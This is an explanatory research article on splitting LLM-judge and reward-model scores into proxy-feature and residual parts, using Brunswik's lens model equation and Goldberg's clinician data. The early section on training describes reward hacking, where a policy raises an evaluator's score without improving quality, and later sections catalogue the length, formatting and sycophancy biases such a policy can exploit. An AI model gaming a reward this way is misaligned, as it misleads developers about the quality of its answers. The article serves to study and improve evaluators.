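# Splitting the scores of LLM judges and reward models into proxy features and a residual: which part tracks quality?

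## What automated evaluators score, and what it means to split a score

An automated evaluator is a program that grades a language model's answers. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most of what people ask of a chatbot (advice, a summary, a letter) has no answer key. Two kinds are common. An **LLM judge** is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers. A **reward model** is a language model trained on many comparisons between pairs of answers to give a single answer a numerical score.

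Evaluators respond to more than the content of an answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. One version of GPT-4 saw its win rate rise from 50% to 64.3% when told to answer with as much detail as possible, and fall to 22.9% when told to be concise. A simple correction is to predict the score from length and other visible features and set the predicted part aside. This assumes that the remainder is the part that tracks quality, which may be false, because long, well-organised answers are often better and the remainder could be mostly noise.

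### How an evaluator arrives at a number

An LLM judge, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines it, receives a question and an answer in a prompt template and outputs a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical templates. With one, the judge writes a step-by-step analysis and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With another, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. A further variant includes a reference answer, which helps with facts the judge may not know. Some newer evaluators use a rubric. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a model first writes a list of criteria for the question, the judge marks each as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first and third scores 4/6, or 0.67.

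A reward model gives its number without any such working. It learns from pairs of answers that people, or other models, have compared, and the usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing without the score of another answer to the same question. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given question therefore changes no prediction, a point that *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth,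 Fein and colleagues, 2026) builds on.

The same formula turns votes into a leaderboard when $s$ stands for the strength of a whole model. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, shows users two anonymous answers and asks them to pick a winner. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) converts these votes into ratings that average 1000. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model has 10-to-1 odds of winning.

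Leaderboards use evaluators' scores to rank models. For each of 805 instructions, AlpacaEval has an LLM judge estimate the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, then averages these probabilities into a win rate. In the *RSI Arena* experiment (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI systems each trained their own language model, and LLM judges scored nine of the 20 benchmarks. Evaluators' scores are also used to select answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts N answers to one question and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

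The scores matter most in training. According to Frick, Li and colleagues in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, training runs that rely on a judge or reward model cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which training adjusts the model, called the policy, to earn a higher average reward while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. In mathematics and code, answers can be checked against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that recent work has an LLM judge assess rubric criteria and combines the results into a reward. The policy may then learn to raise the score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking.

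### Proxy features and how researchers measure them

A **proxy feature** is a measurable property of an answer that may predict the score, the quality, or both. Psychologists who study human judgement call it a cue.

Length is the easiest proxy feature to measure. Researchers count words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). To compare two answers they need the difference in length, but the raw difference is misleading because it ignores how long the answers are. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, therefore divide the difference by the sum of the two lengths. A gap of 20 tokens then becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

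Chatbots write in Markdown, a notation in which double asterisks around a phrase make it bold, so formatting can be detected in the raw text. Zilinskas and colleagues search for those asterisks, lines that start with a hash sign (headings), lines that start with a dash or a number (list items), code blocks and emoji. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, because a reward model may favour an answer that begins with "Sure!".

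Tone has to be labeled rather than counted. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds a five-step scale, from very negative to very positive, to the Chatbot Arena features. *JudgeProfile* (2026) ranks 87 attributes of answers, including confidence, politeness and humour, by their fitted importance for LLM judges' verdicts. Agreement with the user, called sycophancy when it is meant to please, is even harder to label because it depends on both the answer and what the user said. A reader, often another language model, has to work out the user's opinion and check whether the answer endorses it.

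None of these features is a fault in itself. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. *Inside the Unfair Judge* uses the term "scoring bias" only when two inputs with the same meaning differ in surface attributes and receive systematically different scores. Ordinary answers rarely come in such pairs. They differ in wording, length and correctness at once, so the analyst has to settle for a regression.

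### Splitting a score

Suppose that an LLM judge has scored five answers to one question on a scale from 1 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Length (words) | Score | Fitted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| C | 300 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 400 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| E | 500 | 7 | 8 | −1 |

Linear regression finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the line and the scores. Here the line is 3 + 0.01 × length, so the predicted score rises by one point for every hundred words. This prediction, called the fitted score, is the **proxy part** because it is based only on the listed features, in this case length. The actual score minus the fitted score is the **residual part**. Answer D's score of 9 has a proxy part of 7 and a residual part of 2.

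Length explains half of the variance in the judge's scores, and the residuals hold the other half. The mean score is 6, and the squared distances of the five scores from it add up to 20. For the fitted scores, the same sum is 10. When the answers are ranked by residual instead of score, D remains first, but A moves from fourth to second and E from second to fourth.

Lamparth and colleagues define the split for a reward model in the same way, with any number of features. The reward is the weighted sum of features that best approximates it over a fixed set of answers, plus a residual that has no linear relation to any of the features. They point out that the weights, and therefore the residual, depend on the set of answers and the list of features as well as on the reward model.

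The residual is thus the part of the score that the listed features don't explain. It may include the judge's reaction to correctness, a reaction to some feature that nobody counted, or a nonlinear effect of length. If D is full of bold text, for example, adding bold text to the regression might move part of that +2 into the proxy part. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that LLM judges return different verdicts across paraphrases and repeated runs, so some of the residual is inconsistency.

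For pairwise verdicts, the analyst adds the feature differences to the Bradley–Terry formula, alongside the difference in the models' strengths. The fitted strengths then correspond roughly to the residual, the share of a model's success that the features don't explain. Dubois and colleagues correct AlpacaEval by setting the length difference to zero, which gives a predicted win rate for answers of equal length. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard makes a similar adjustment for length and formatting, and Huang and colleagues report that it has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

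### What counts as true quality

Checking whether A is really better than E requires a **criterion**, a measure of quality independent of the score, which the table does not include. If a fact-checker finds A and D correct and the other three wrong, the correct answers have the two highest residuals, and length does not help identify them. If D and E are correct instead, they have the two highest fitted scores, and the residual lowers E's score even though E is correct. The scores and the split are the same in both cases. The **validity** of a score, or of one of its parts, is its correlation with the criterion. The lens model equation, an identity from the study of human judgement, expresses the validity of the whole score as the sum of a cue-based term and a residual term.

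Researchers have used several criteria. When questions have checkable answers, they can use verified correctness. Frick and colleagues took 2,555 prompts from benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, sampled 32 answers to each, and labelled every answer right or wrong. When there is no answer key, researchers can use expert ratings instead. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tried to predict how professors would rate 111 of their graduate students. The same article describes studies that used later outcomes, such as whether a firm went bankrupt within three years or how long a patient survived. Another criterion is the preference of ordinary people, as recorded in the votes of arena users. Dubois and colleagues treat those votes only as a "silver standard", because internet users may also attend to surface features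 instead of factual accuracy.

Even for the same evaluator, a proxy part made of length can look valid when quality is measured by human votes and worthless when it is measured by verified correctness. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that uses only length. On hard prompts it agreed with 59.8% of human votes, compared with 66.6% for the best trained reward model in their comparison. On verified correctness the rule averaged 0.46, slightly worse than chance, while the same reward model averaged 0.69. Huang and colleagues found a similar divergence in 2026. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive human votes, and the model with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth of ten in the human ranking.

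### Three answers

Researchers who build length-controlled metrics and "debiased" reward models treat the residual as the quality signal. Dubois and colleagues describe a judge's verdict as a mix of a direct effect of quality and indirect effects that pass through features such as length, and say that controlling for those features leaves the direct effect. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) states the aim as a question: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" *CoLD* (2025) subtracts a length component from a reward to recover the "semantic" reward. ODIN, a method described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), separates the reward into quality and length components and discards the length component before the policy trains on the reward.

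An older tradition in psychology holds nearly the opposite, that the valid part of a judgement is the part observable cues can explain. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, argued that regressing a clinician's judgements on the cues keeps the clinician's strategy but removes the random error caused by boredom, fatigue and distraction, and that this error can only lower accuracy. Dawes likewise held that a linear model can outperform the judge it is based on, because it extracts the judge's underlying policy from variable behaviour.

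Others argue that splitting a score cannot by itself show which part tracks quality. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons between answers determine only the sum of an answer's quality and its presentation bonus, so how that sum is divided depends on the analyst's assumptions. Lamparth and colleagues prove that removing a bias, shifting it onto another feature and overcorrecting for it can look identical on a fixed set of answers. People who take this view want evidence from outside the scores, either trusted measurements of quality or experiments that deliberately change an answer's presentation. *VoirDire* (2026) uses such experiments to identify which shifts in LLM judges' scores come from nuisance changes.

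## The algebra of the split: how much validity each part carries

Once a criterion is available, the three answers become claims about numbers that an analyst can compute with the lens model equation, which psychologists worked out in 1964 to study human judges. Applied to an evaluator's score, the equation gives the validity of the proxy part, the validity of the residual part, and the validity lost by discarding either.

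### Brunswik's lens

Egon Brunswik studied how people perceive their natural surroundings, where the cues they rely on are fallible. According to Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, he took the image of a lens from his colleague Fritz Heider and added experiments and measurement. On one side of the lens is the thing to be judged, which the judge cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather. On the other side is the judgement. Between them are the cues, such as today's temperature. Each cue has one relation to the truth and another to the judgement, and the judge is accurate to the extent that the two sets of relations match.

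Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinical psychology in 1955. He had ten clinicians estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

For an automated evaluator, the hidden variable is the quality of an answer, the cues are proxy features, and the judgement is the score. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens this way, writing a language model's judgement as a weighted sum of cues to check whether the model and an organisation weight the same cues in the same direction. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) adds a second lens inside the model, so that the first covers how the model encodes a text's cues and the second covers how it turns that encoding into an answer. The algebra below needs only the final score.

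### From two regressions to one equation

Take a set of answers, each with a score, a measurement of quality and values for the same list of features. Run two regressions. One predicts the score from the features, as in the earlier example with five answers. The other predicts quality from the same features. Each regression splits its target into a prediction and a residual:

$$S = \hat{S} + U, \qquad Q = \hat{Q} + V$$

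Here $S$ is the score, $\hat{S}$ its proxy part and $U$ its residual part. $Q$ is quality, $\hat{Q}$ is the quality one would expect from the features alone, and $V$ is the quality that the features miss. Rescale $S$ and $Q$ so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation $r$, the validity of the score, is then the same as their covariance, which multiplies out into four terms:

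$$r = \text{cov}(\hat{S}, \hat{Q}) + \text{cov}(\hat{S}, V) + \text{cov}(U, \hat{Q}) + \text{cov}(U, V)$$

The two middle terms are zero. A least-squares residual is uncorrelated with every feature in the regression, and $\hat{S}$ and $\hat{Q}$ are both weighted sums of those features. So $V$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{S}$, and $U$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{Q}$.

Each remaining covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $\hat{S}$ is the multiple correlation $R_s$, a measure of how well the features predict the score. The residual has the rest of the variance, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. The same holds for quality, with $R_e$ in place of $R_s$. With $G$ for the correlation between the two predictions and $C$ for the correlation between the two residuals, the result is

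$$r = R_s R_e\,G + \sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}\;C$$

This is the lens model equation. Hammond and his collaborators published an earlier version, which Tucker reworked in *A suggested alternative formulation in the developments by Hursch, Hammond, and Hursch* (1964). The subscripts stand for "subject" (the judge) and "environment".

| Term | What it correlates | Meaning for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
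| $r$ | Score and quality | Validity of the full score |
| $R_s$ | Score and its prediction from the features | How closely the score follows the features |
| $R_e$ | Quality and its prediction from the features | How closely quality follows the features |
| $G$ | The two predictions | Whether answers whose features predict a high score also have features that predict high quality |
| $C$ | The two residuals | Whether answers that score higher than their features predict are also better than their features predict |

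The equation is an identity, so it holds for any scores and any criterion, including one coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, as long as both regressions use the same features and the same answers. The features do not have to cause either the score or the quality. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extended the equation to compare judges who rely on different sets of cues.

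$R_s$ is the only one of the five terms that an analyst can compute without a criterion, so it is the easiest for studies of evaluators to report. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward in a standard reward model. If length is the only feature on the list, $R_s$ is 0.533 and length accounts for 28% of the variance in the rewards. The paper calls the pattern spurious, partly because the training data had no explicit preference for length. But $R_s$ describes only the evaluator, and a reward model could produce the same 0.533 by favoring padding or by favoring thorough answers, which are better and tend to be longer.

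A high $G$ does not show that the judge uses the features that determine quality. Suppose an LLM judge responds only to length, quality depends only on the number of worked examples, and the two features correlate at 0.9. Then $G$ is also 0.9. With only one feature on the list, $G$ must be 1 or −1, because both predictions are linear functions of that feature.

### The validity of each part

The same steps give the validity of each part on its own. The proxy part covaries with quality only through $\hat{Q}$, and the residual part only through $V$. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviation of the part in question leaves

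$$a = G\,R_e, \qquad b = C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$$

where $a$ is the validity of the proxy part and $b$ is the validity of the residual part. Goldberg reached the first formula by asking what happens when a judge follows the regression perfectly, so that $R_s$ is 1 and the residual disappears. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe $G R_e$ as the accuracy one would get by replacing a judge with the model of the judge.

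The full score mixes the two parts in proportions that the evaluator has fixed:

$$r = R_s\,a + \sqrt{1-R_s^2}\;b$$

$R_s$ determines how much of the score comes from each part, but it appears in neither $a$ nor $b$, so it doesn't affect how valid either part is. An evaluator's score may therefore come mostly from its more valid part or mostly from its less valid one.

Removing the effect of length can raise or lower the validity of the scores, as the five answers from the earlier example show. Length accounted for half of the variance in the judge's scores, so $R_s$ is 0.71. If answers A and D are the correct ones, the proxy part has a validity of −0.29, the residual part 0.87 and the full score 0.41, so removing the effect of length roughly doubles the validity. If D and E are correct instead, the proxy part has a validity of 0.87, the residual part 0.29 and the full score 0.82, so removing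 the effect of length lowers the validity by about two thirds.

If human raters add random error to the quality measurements, $a$ and $b$ shrink by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. A biased criterion, such as votes from people who favour long answers, is a more serious problem because collecting more ratings will not correct it.

### How much of the proxy part to remove

Removing the proxy part and keeping it whole are two points on a scale. An analyst who knows $a$ and $b$ can give the two parts any weights. Standardise both parts so that each has a variance of 1, and give them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Because the parts have no correlation with each other, the validity of the combination is

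$$\frac{w_1 a + w_2 b}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

This expression is largest when the weights are in the ratio $a$ to $b$, where it equals $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. It is the length of the vector $(a,b)$ times the cosine of its angle to the vector $(w_1,w_2)$, so it peaks when the two vectors point the same way. Dropping the proxy part from this best combination leaves a validity of $b$, and dropping the residual part leaves $a$. Either step lowers the validity unless the dropped part has a validity of exactly zero.

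Two hypothetical evaluators illustrate what the formulas imply. The first grades answers to factual questions, where presentation has little to do with correctness. The second grades letters of advice, where the better letters tend to be fuller and more clearly organised.

| | Factual questions | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $R_e$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| $R_s$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $C$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
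| Validity of the proxy part, $a$ | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Validity of the residual part, $b$ | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Validity of the full score, $r$ | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Validity of the best combination | 0.50 | 0.63 |

With the factual questions, the residual is over three times as valid as the proxy part, which looks like an ideal setting for a length-and-format correction. Yet the correction raises validity only from 0.472 to 0.477. The proxy part dilutes the score, but it also contributes a little validity of its own, and the two effects nearly cancel. In general, if $a$ is positive, removing the whole proxy part helps only when

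$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{1+\sqrt{1-R_s^2}}{R_s}$$

For this evaluator the threshold is 3, and the actual ratio is about 3.2. For the reward model whose scores correlate at 0.533 with length, the residual would have to be about 3.5 times as valid as length for full removal to improve validity. The threshold rises as $R_s$ falls, because a score that hardly follows the features is already mostly residual, so full removal can improve it only slightly.

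Subtracting only 58% of the proxy part does better, bringing the factual evaluator's validity to its maximum of 0.50. The improvement is small because validities from uncorrelated sources add as squares, and 0.15 squared is only 9% of 0.50 squared.

Fully removing the proxy part lowers the advice evaluator's validity from 0.55 to 0.07, since nearly all of the evaluator's information about quality was in its response to the features. Keeping the proxy part and discarding the residual instead raises validity to 0.63. This is Goldberg's argument for replacing clinicians with models of themselves, and it works here because the residual is large and almost unrelated to quality. The best combination of the two parts is barely more valid than the proxy part alone.

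The case for removal is strongest when $a$ is negative, meaning that the evaluator rewards features that go with worse answers. If $G$ for the factual evaluator changes from 0.5 to −0.5 and everything else stays the same, the proxy part has a validity of −0.15 and the validity of the full score falls to 0.29. Removing the proxy part raises it to 0.48. This is still not quite optimal, because a feature that predicts bad answers is useful information. Reaching the maximum of 0.50 requires subtracting about 1.4 times the proxy part from the full score, so that the corrected score penalises the features the evaluator rewarded.

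Evaluators can use informative cues in the wrong direction. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, a judgement with a known right answer. Simple word statistics separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. In pilot work, the smallest of four commercial models gave confidence ratings that ordered chat messages well below chance. These results show that valid cues in a text do not guarantee a positive $G$, although Laubrock did not split the answers by regression and the models judged authorship rather than quality.

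Human judges have mostly resembled the advice evaluator. Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens-model results for 259 task settings from 78 papers and found averages of 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$ and 0.05 for $C$. The judges' validity averaged 0.55, and the validity of the models built from their judgements averaged 0.64. These figures are not a safe guide to LLM judges, because most of the settings were laboratory tasks, often with two or three cues, and many of the experimental papers reported no value for $C$, which Karelaia and Hogarth then set to zero.

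### What a residual can contain

The algebra assigns a validity to the residual but doesn't identify the source of that validity. The residual can contain at least four things, which affect $C$ differently.

**Random error** is inconsistency between repeated ratings, caused for example by a clinician's fatigue or an LLM judge's random sampling of words. It is unrelated to quality and pulls $C$ towards zero. If half of the residual's variance is random error, $b$ is about 71% of what it would otherwise be. Averaging repeated scores of the same answer removes this error.

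Even with sampling turned off, however, the residual can contain things other than quality. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries on four dimensions, with no randomness in the choice of words. They then predicted each rating from the summary's estimated quality, the judge's strictness and the dimension's strictness. A substantial residual remained, even though this prediction, unlike a regression on proxy features, already included estimated quality. Cong and colleagues say that large residuals may reflect disagreement between judges, a poorly fitting statistical model or structure that the model leaves out. The model evidently did leave out some structure, because they could use properties such as length, vocabulary and the number of digits to partly predict which summaries would produce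 large residuals among LLM judges and small ones among human raters.

**Valid nonlinear use of the features.** Suppose five answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words deserve scores of 1, 4, 5, 4 and 1, because the short ones leave things out and the long ones ramble. A perfect judge gives exactly those scores. The best straight-line fit of score on length is flat, so $R_s$ and $R_e$ are both zero and the residual holds all of the judge's validity. If we add the square of the length to the feature list, the regression fits the scores exactly and all the validity moves into the proxy part, although the judge and the answers are the same.

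**Valid information that nobody listed.** An LLM judge that finds a wrong step in a proof is using information that no count of words or headings can capture. Advocates of the residual hope it contains information of this kind. Lens-model studies offer some indirect support. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $C$ of 0.03 when experimenters gave people ready-made cue values, and 0.13 when people had to work out the cues themselves. They read the higher value as a sign that people were using information missing from the researchers' models. An evaluator that reads a whole answer is closer to the second situation.

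*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added labels about source, recency or social identity to pairs of answers. Several LLM judges changed their verdicts, usually without mentioning the labels in their explanations, and the shifts were larger for creative writing than for factual questions. A regression on length and formatting omits these proxies, so their effects would fall into the residual. If the labels are unrelated to quality, these effects lower $C$ just as random error does, but averaging repeated scores will not remove them because the judge reacts the same way each time.

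An unlisted proxy can also raise $C$. Suppose the stronger models in a test set happen to write in a more confident tone, and the judge gives confident answers higher scores. If confidence isn't on the feature list, its effect falls into the residual, which will look valid as long as the stronger models keep that tone. A positive $b$ therefore shows that the residual tracks quality on these answers, but not that the evaluator has understood them.

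### Why the same score can split differently

The example of the five lengths shows that the feature list decides what counts as residual. Adding a feature changes how validity is divided between the two terms, but not the validity of the full score. On a given set of answers, extra features never lower $R_s$ or $R_e$. If an analyst also added the number of correct steps, the number of false claims and whether the answer addresses the question, most of the evaluator's validity would fall in the "proxy" part. The claim that the residual is the quality signal therefore depends on limiting the list to surface features of the text, and some features, such as the number of worked examples, are hard to classify as surface or substance.

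With many features and few answers, a regression also fits chance patterns in the sample. Karelaia and Hogarth warn that the validity of a model of the judge can really be tested only on cases outside the sample, and the same applies to the validity of a proxy part.

Errors in measuring the features also matter, because regressing on imperfect labels removes only part of a trait. A program can count words exactly, but a labeller scoring sycophancy or confidence will make mistakes. Suppose that an evaluator scores answers purely by how sycophantic they are, and that 80% of the variance in the sycophancy labels is real and 20% is labelling error. The residual will then hold 20% of the variance in the scores and correlate at 0.45 with true sycophancy, so an analyst would be wrong to assume that the regression had removed sycophancy.

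Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. *Dangers of residual confounding* examined cognitive ability, socioeconomic background and education, and found that any two of them remained positively associated after adjustment for the third. The most likely explanation, it concluded, was measurement error. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that large samples make spurious correlations easier to detect. With a hundred thousand scored answers, a small positive $C$ will be statistically significant even if it comes entirely from poorly measured features.

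The set of answers also affects the split, in part because scores vary both between questions and between answers to the same question. If hard questions draw long answers with low scores, but longer answers to any single question score higher, the two tendencies can cancel, so that a regression over all the answers finds no effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues found a version of this when they applied a published length correction to five reward models. Over all AlpacaEval answers together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, the four state-of-the-art reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in size than the correlations before it. Best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same question, so the same-question correlations are the relevant ones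 for that purpose.

Reward models give a second reason to work within questions, since their scores include an arbitrary constant for each question, and a pooled regression treats differences in that constant as meaningful. Subtracting each question's average from the scores, the features and the quality measurements before running the regressions removes the problem. The split can still change afterward, because a policy trained on the score will produce different answers, with different correlations among features, score and quality.

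### When a feature is part of quality

The formulas treat length as separate from quality and only correlated with it. But when an answer is longer because it contains more of what the user needed, the proxy part of its score reflects real quality.

Even a perfect evaluator's score can correlate with length. Let quality be equal parts thoroughness and accuracy, and let length be equal parts thoroughness and padding, with the three ingredients uncorrelated. The evaluator's score equals quality exactly, so it has a validity of 1 and no bias. It still correlates at 0.5 with length because both include thoroughness. A regression on length gives $R_s = R_e = 0.5$ and $G = C = 1$. The proxy part has a validity of 0.50 and the residual part 0.87.

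"Debiasing" this evaluator thus lowers its validity from 1 to 0.87. Relative to accuracy, thoroughness has half the weight in the residual that it had in the original score. The residual also penalizes padding, which the original score did not, so if two answers were equally thorough and accurate, the wordier one would score lower. Some developers might welcome that penalty, but it is an error under the stated definition of quality.

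Something similar appears to happen in practice. When *CoLD* tested a plain length penalty on its own, without the rest of its method, solutions to mathematics problems became shorter but no more often correct, and accuracy could fall. The paper suggests that the penalty removed useful reasoning steps along with redundant ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) likewise treats the preference for length as more than a spurious correlation, citing earlier work that separates the desirability of an answer from the density of its information, and notes that existing corrections often go too far. Its stated goal is to keep verbosity alone from leading a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, which is narrower than removing all relation between score and length. Experiments can check this by changing length while holding correctness fixed.

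Lamparth and colleagues propose a test of whether a length correction is too strong or misdirected. The developer subtracts different fractions of the length term, optimises a policy against each resulting score, and measures the true quality of the outputs. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was merely too strong. If none does, the correction has removed something that was part of quality. For the perfect evaluator described above, the best fraction to subtract is zero, even on a fixed set of answers.

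## Clinicians: when a model of the judge beats the judge

Replacing a judge with a regression makes sense only if the residual is mostly error. Goldberg wanted to know whether this holds for clinicians, because a formula fitted to their ratings could improve predictions where outcomes are seldom known. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide but seldom learns what happened, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes. If a formula fitted to the psychologist's ratings were more accurate than the ratings themselves, the centre could use it instead. Testing this, however, required a task with known outcomes.

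### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

The psychologist Paul Meehl had already collected suitable data. The cues were scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives each patient a profile of 11 numbers. Most of these numbers measure how closely the patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder. Meehl gathered the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, whose staff had diagnosed 47% of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. He then had 29 clinical psychologists rate every patient, from the profile alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

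Meehl chose the task because it looked unfavourable to a linear model. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, so a weighted sum of separate scales should have been "a very poor substitute" for reading the whole profile.

Goldberg regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 scores and used the fitted ratings as the model of that judge. The criterion was the hospital's diagnosis. He repeated the analysis for a "composite judge", the average of all 29 ratings of each profile. The table gives his results for the full set of patients, with the validities of the two parts and of their best combination calculated from the formulas in the previous section.

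| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| $R_e$ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $R_s$ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| $C$ | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Validity of the rating, $r$ | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the proxy part (the model), $a$ | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Validity of the residual part, $b$ | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Validity of the best combination | 0.32 | 0.35 |

For the typical clinician, the residual held 41% of the variance in the ratings and had less than a quarter of the proxy part's validity. Discarding it raised validity from 0.28 to 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more valid than the clinicians they modeled, and none of the other four fell short by more than about 0.01. The residual still had some value, since keeping about a quarter of it would have raised validity slightly further, to 0.32.

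The model removes a clinician's inconsistency but keeps the clinician's weights, which were the larger problem. The best possible linear combination of the 11 scales correlated at 0.46 with the diagnoses. A simple formula that adds three of the scales and subtracts two others reached 0.44. Removing the residual raised the typical clinician's correlation by 0.03, while ideal weights would have raised it by another 0.15. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) compared the clinicians' weights with the ideal weights in Meehl's data and found that the clinicians gave signs of pathology too much weight relative to other information, a mistake that a model of the judge reproduces on every profile.

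### New patients

To test the models on new patients, Goldberg built each one on some of the profiles and compared its accuracy with the clinician's on the rest. Models built on half of the profiles were more accurate in 86% of the comparisons, the same share as before. The share fell to 79% for models built on a seventh of the profiles (123) and to 72% for those built on a tenth (86). The average advantage fell only from 0.03 to 0.02.

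He ran a harder test on the 200 patients of a single clinic. Models built on 33 of them, three for each scale in the regression, still did better than 62% of the clinicians on the remaining 167. So a fairly short record of someone's ratings was enough to build a useful replacement.

### What averaging does to the residual

Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings reversed the result. The averaged rating had a validity of 0.35 and its model 0.33, so discarding the residual lowered validity. The averaged rating was also more valid than the typical clinician's model, at 0.31, and Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally improve accuracy more than modelling them does. The drawback of pooling is that every clinician has to rate every patient.

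Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings averages their proxy parts and their residuals separately. How much of the residual remains depends on how much the clinicians' residuals have in common. Tiredness and distraction affect different clinicians on different profiles. If the residuals were only independent errors like these, averaging would remove 97% of their variance. Averaging does not reduce the effect of a habit that all the clinicians share, such as treating one very high score as decisive.

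Averaging also preserves the residual's covariance with the diagnosis, because the covariance of an average is the average of the covariances. Validity is this covariance divided by the product of the residual's and the diagnosis's standard deviations. When the errors cancel, the residual's standard deviation shrinks and the diagnosis's stays the same, so validity rises.

The size of the rise gives a rough idea of how much the clinicians shared. Meehl had required all of them to spread their ratings over the scale in the same way, so their ratings are comparable. For the residual's validity to rise from 0.07 to 0.12, its standard deviation must have fallen by about 40% and its variance by about 60%, far short of 97%. Roughly a third of the variance in a typical clinician's residual was therefore common to the group. *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* calls the systematic nonlinear part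 that a community of judges shares "communal nonlinearity" and examines how accurately it predicts.

Averaging preserves both shared misconceptions and shared insights, and distinguishing them requires a criterion. In these data, the shared part of the residual was, on balance, informative.

Whether to keep a residual at its existing weight comes down to comparing $r$ with $a$. If $a$ is positive, the full rating is more valid than the model when

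$$\frac{b}{a} > \sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

For the typical clinician, the threshold on the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.36 and the ratio is 0.23, so the residual should be dropped. For the averaged rating, the threshold falls to 0.24 and the ratio rises to 0.35, so the residual should be kept. Averaging lowers the threshold by making the residual a smaller part of the rating, and raises the ratio by making the residual more valid.

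Averaging repeated scores from one LLM judge helps less than averaging across 29 people, because it leaves that judge's quirks in place instead of diluting them.

### What a straight-line model loses

The clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so any validity in their residuals had to come from using those scores nonlinearly, not from outside information about the patients. Goldberg later tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly used with the MMPI, but only one correlated significantly with the part of the diagnosis that a linear model missed, and chance alone could explain that correlation.

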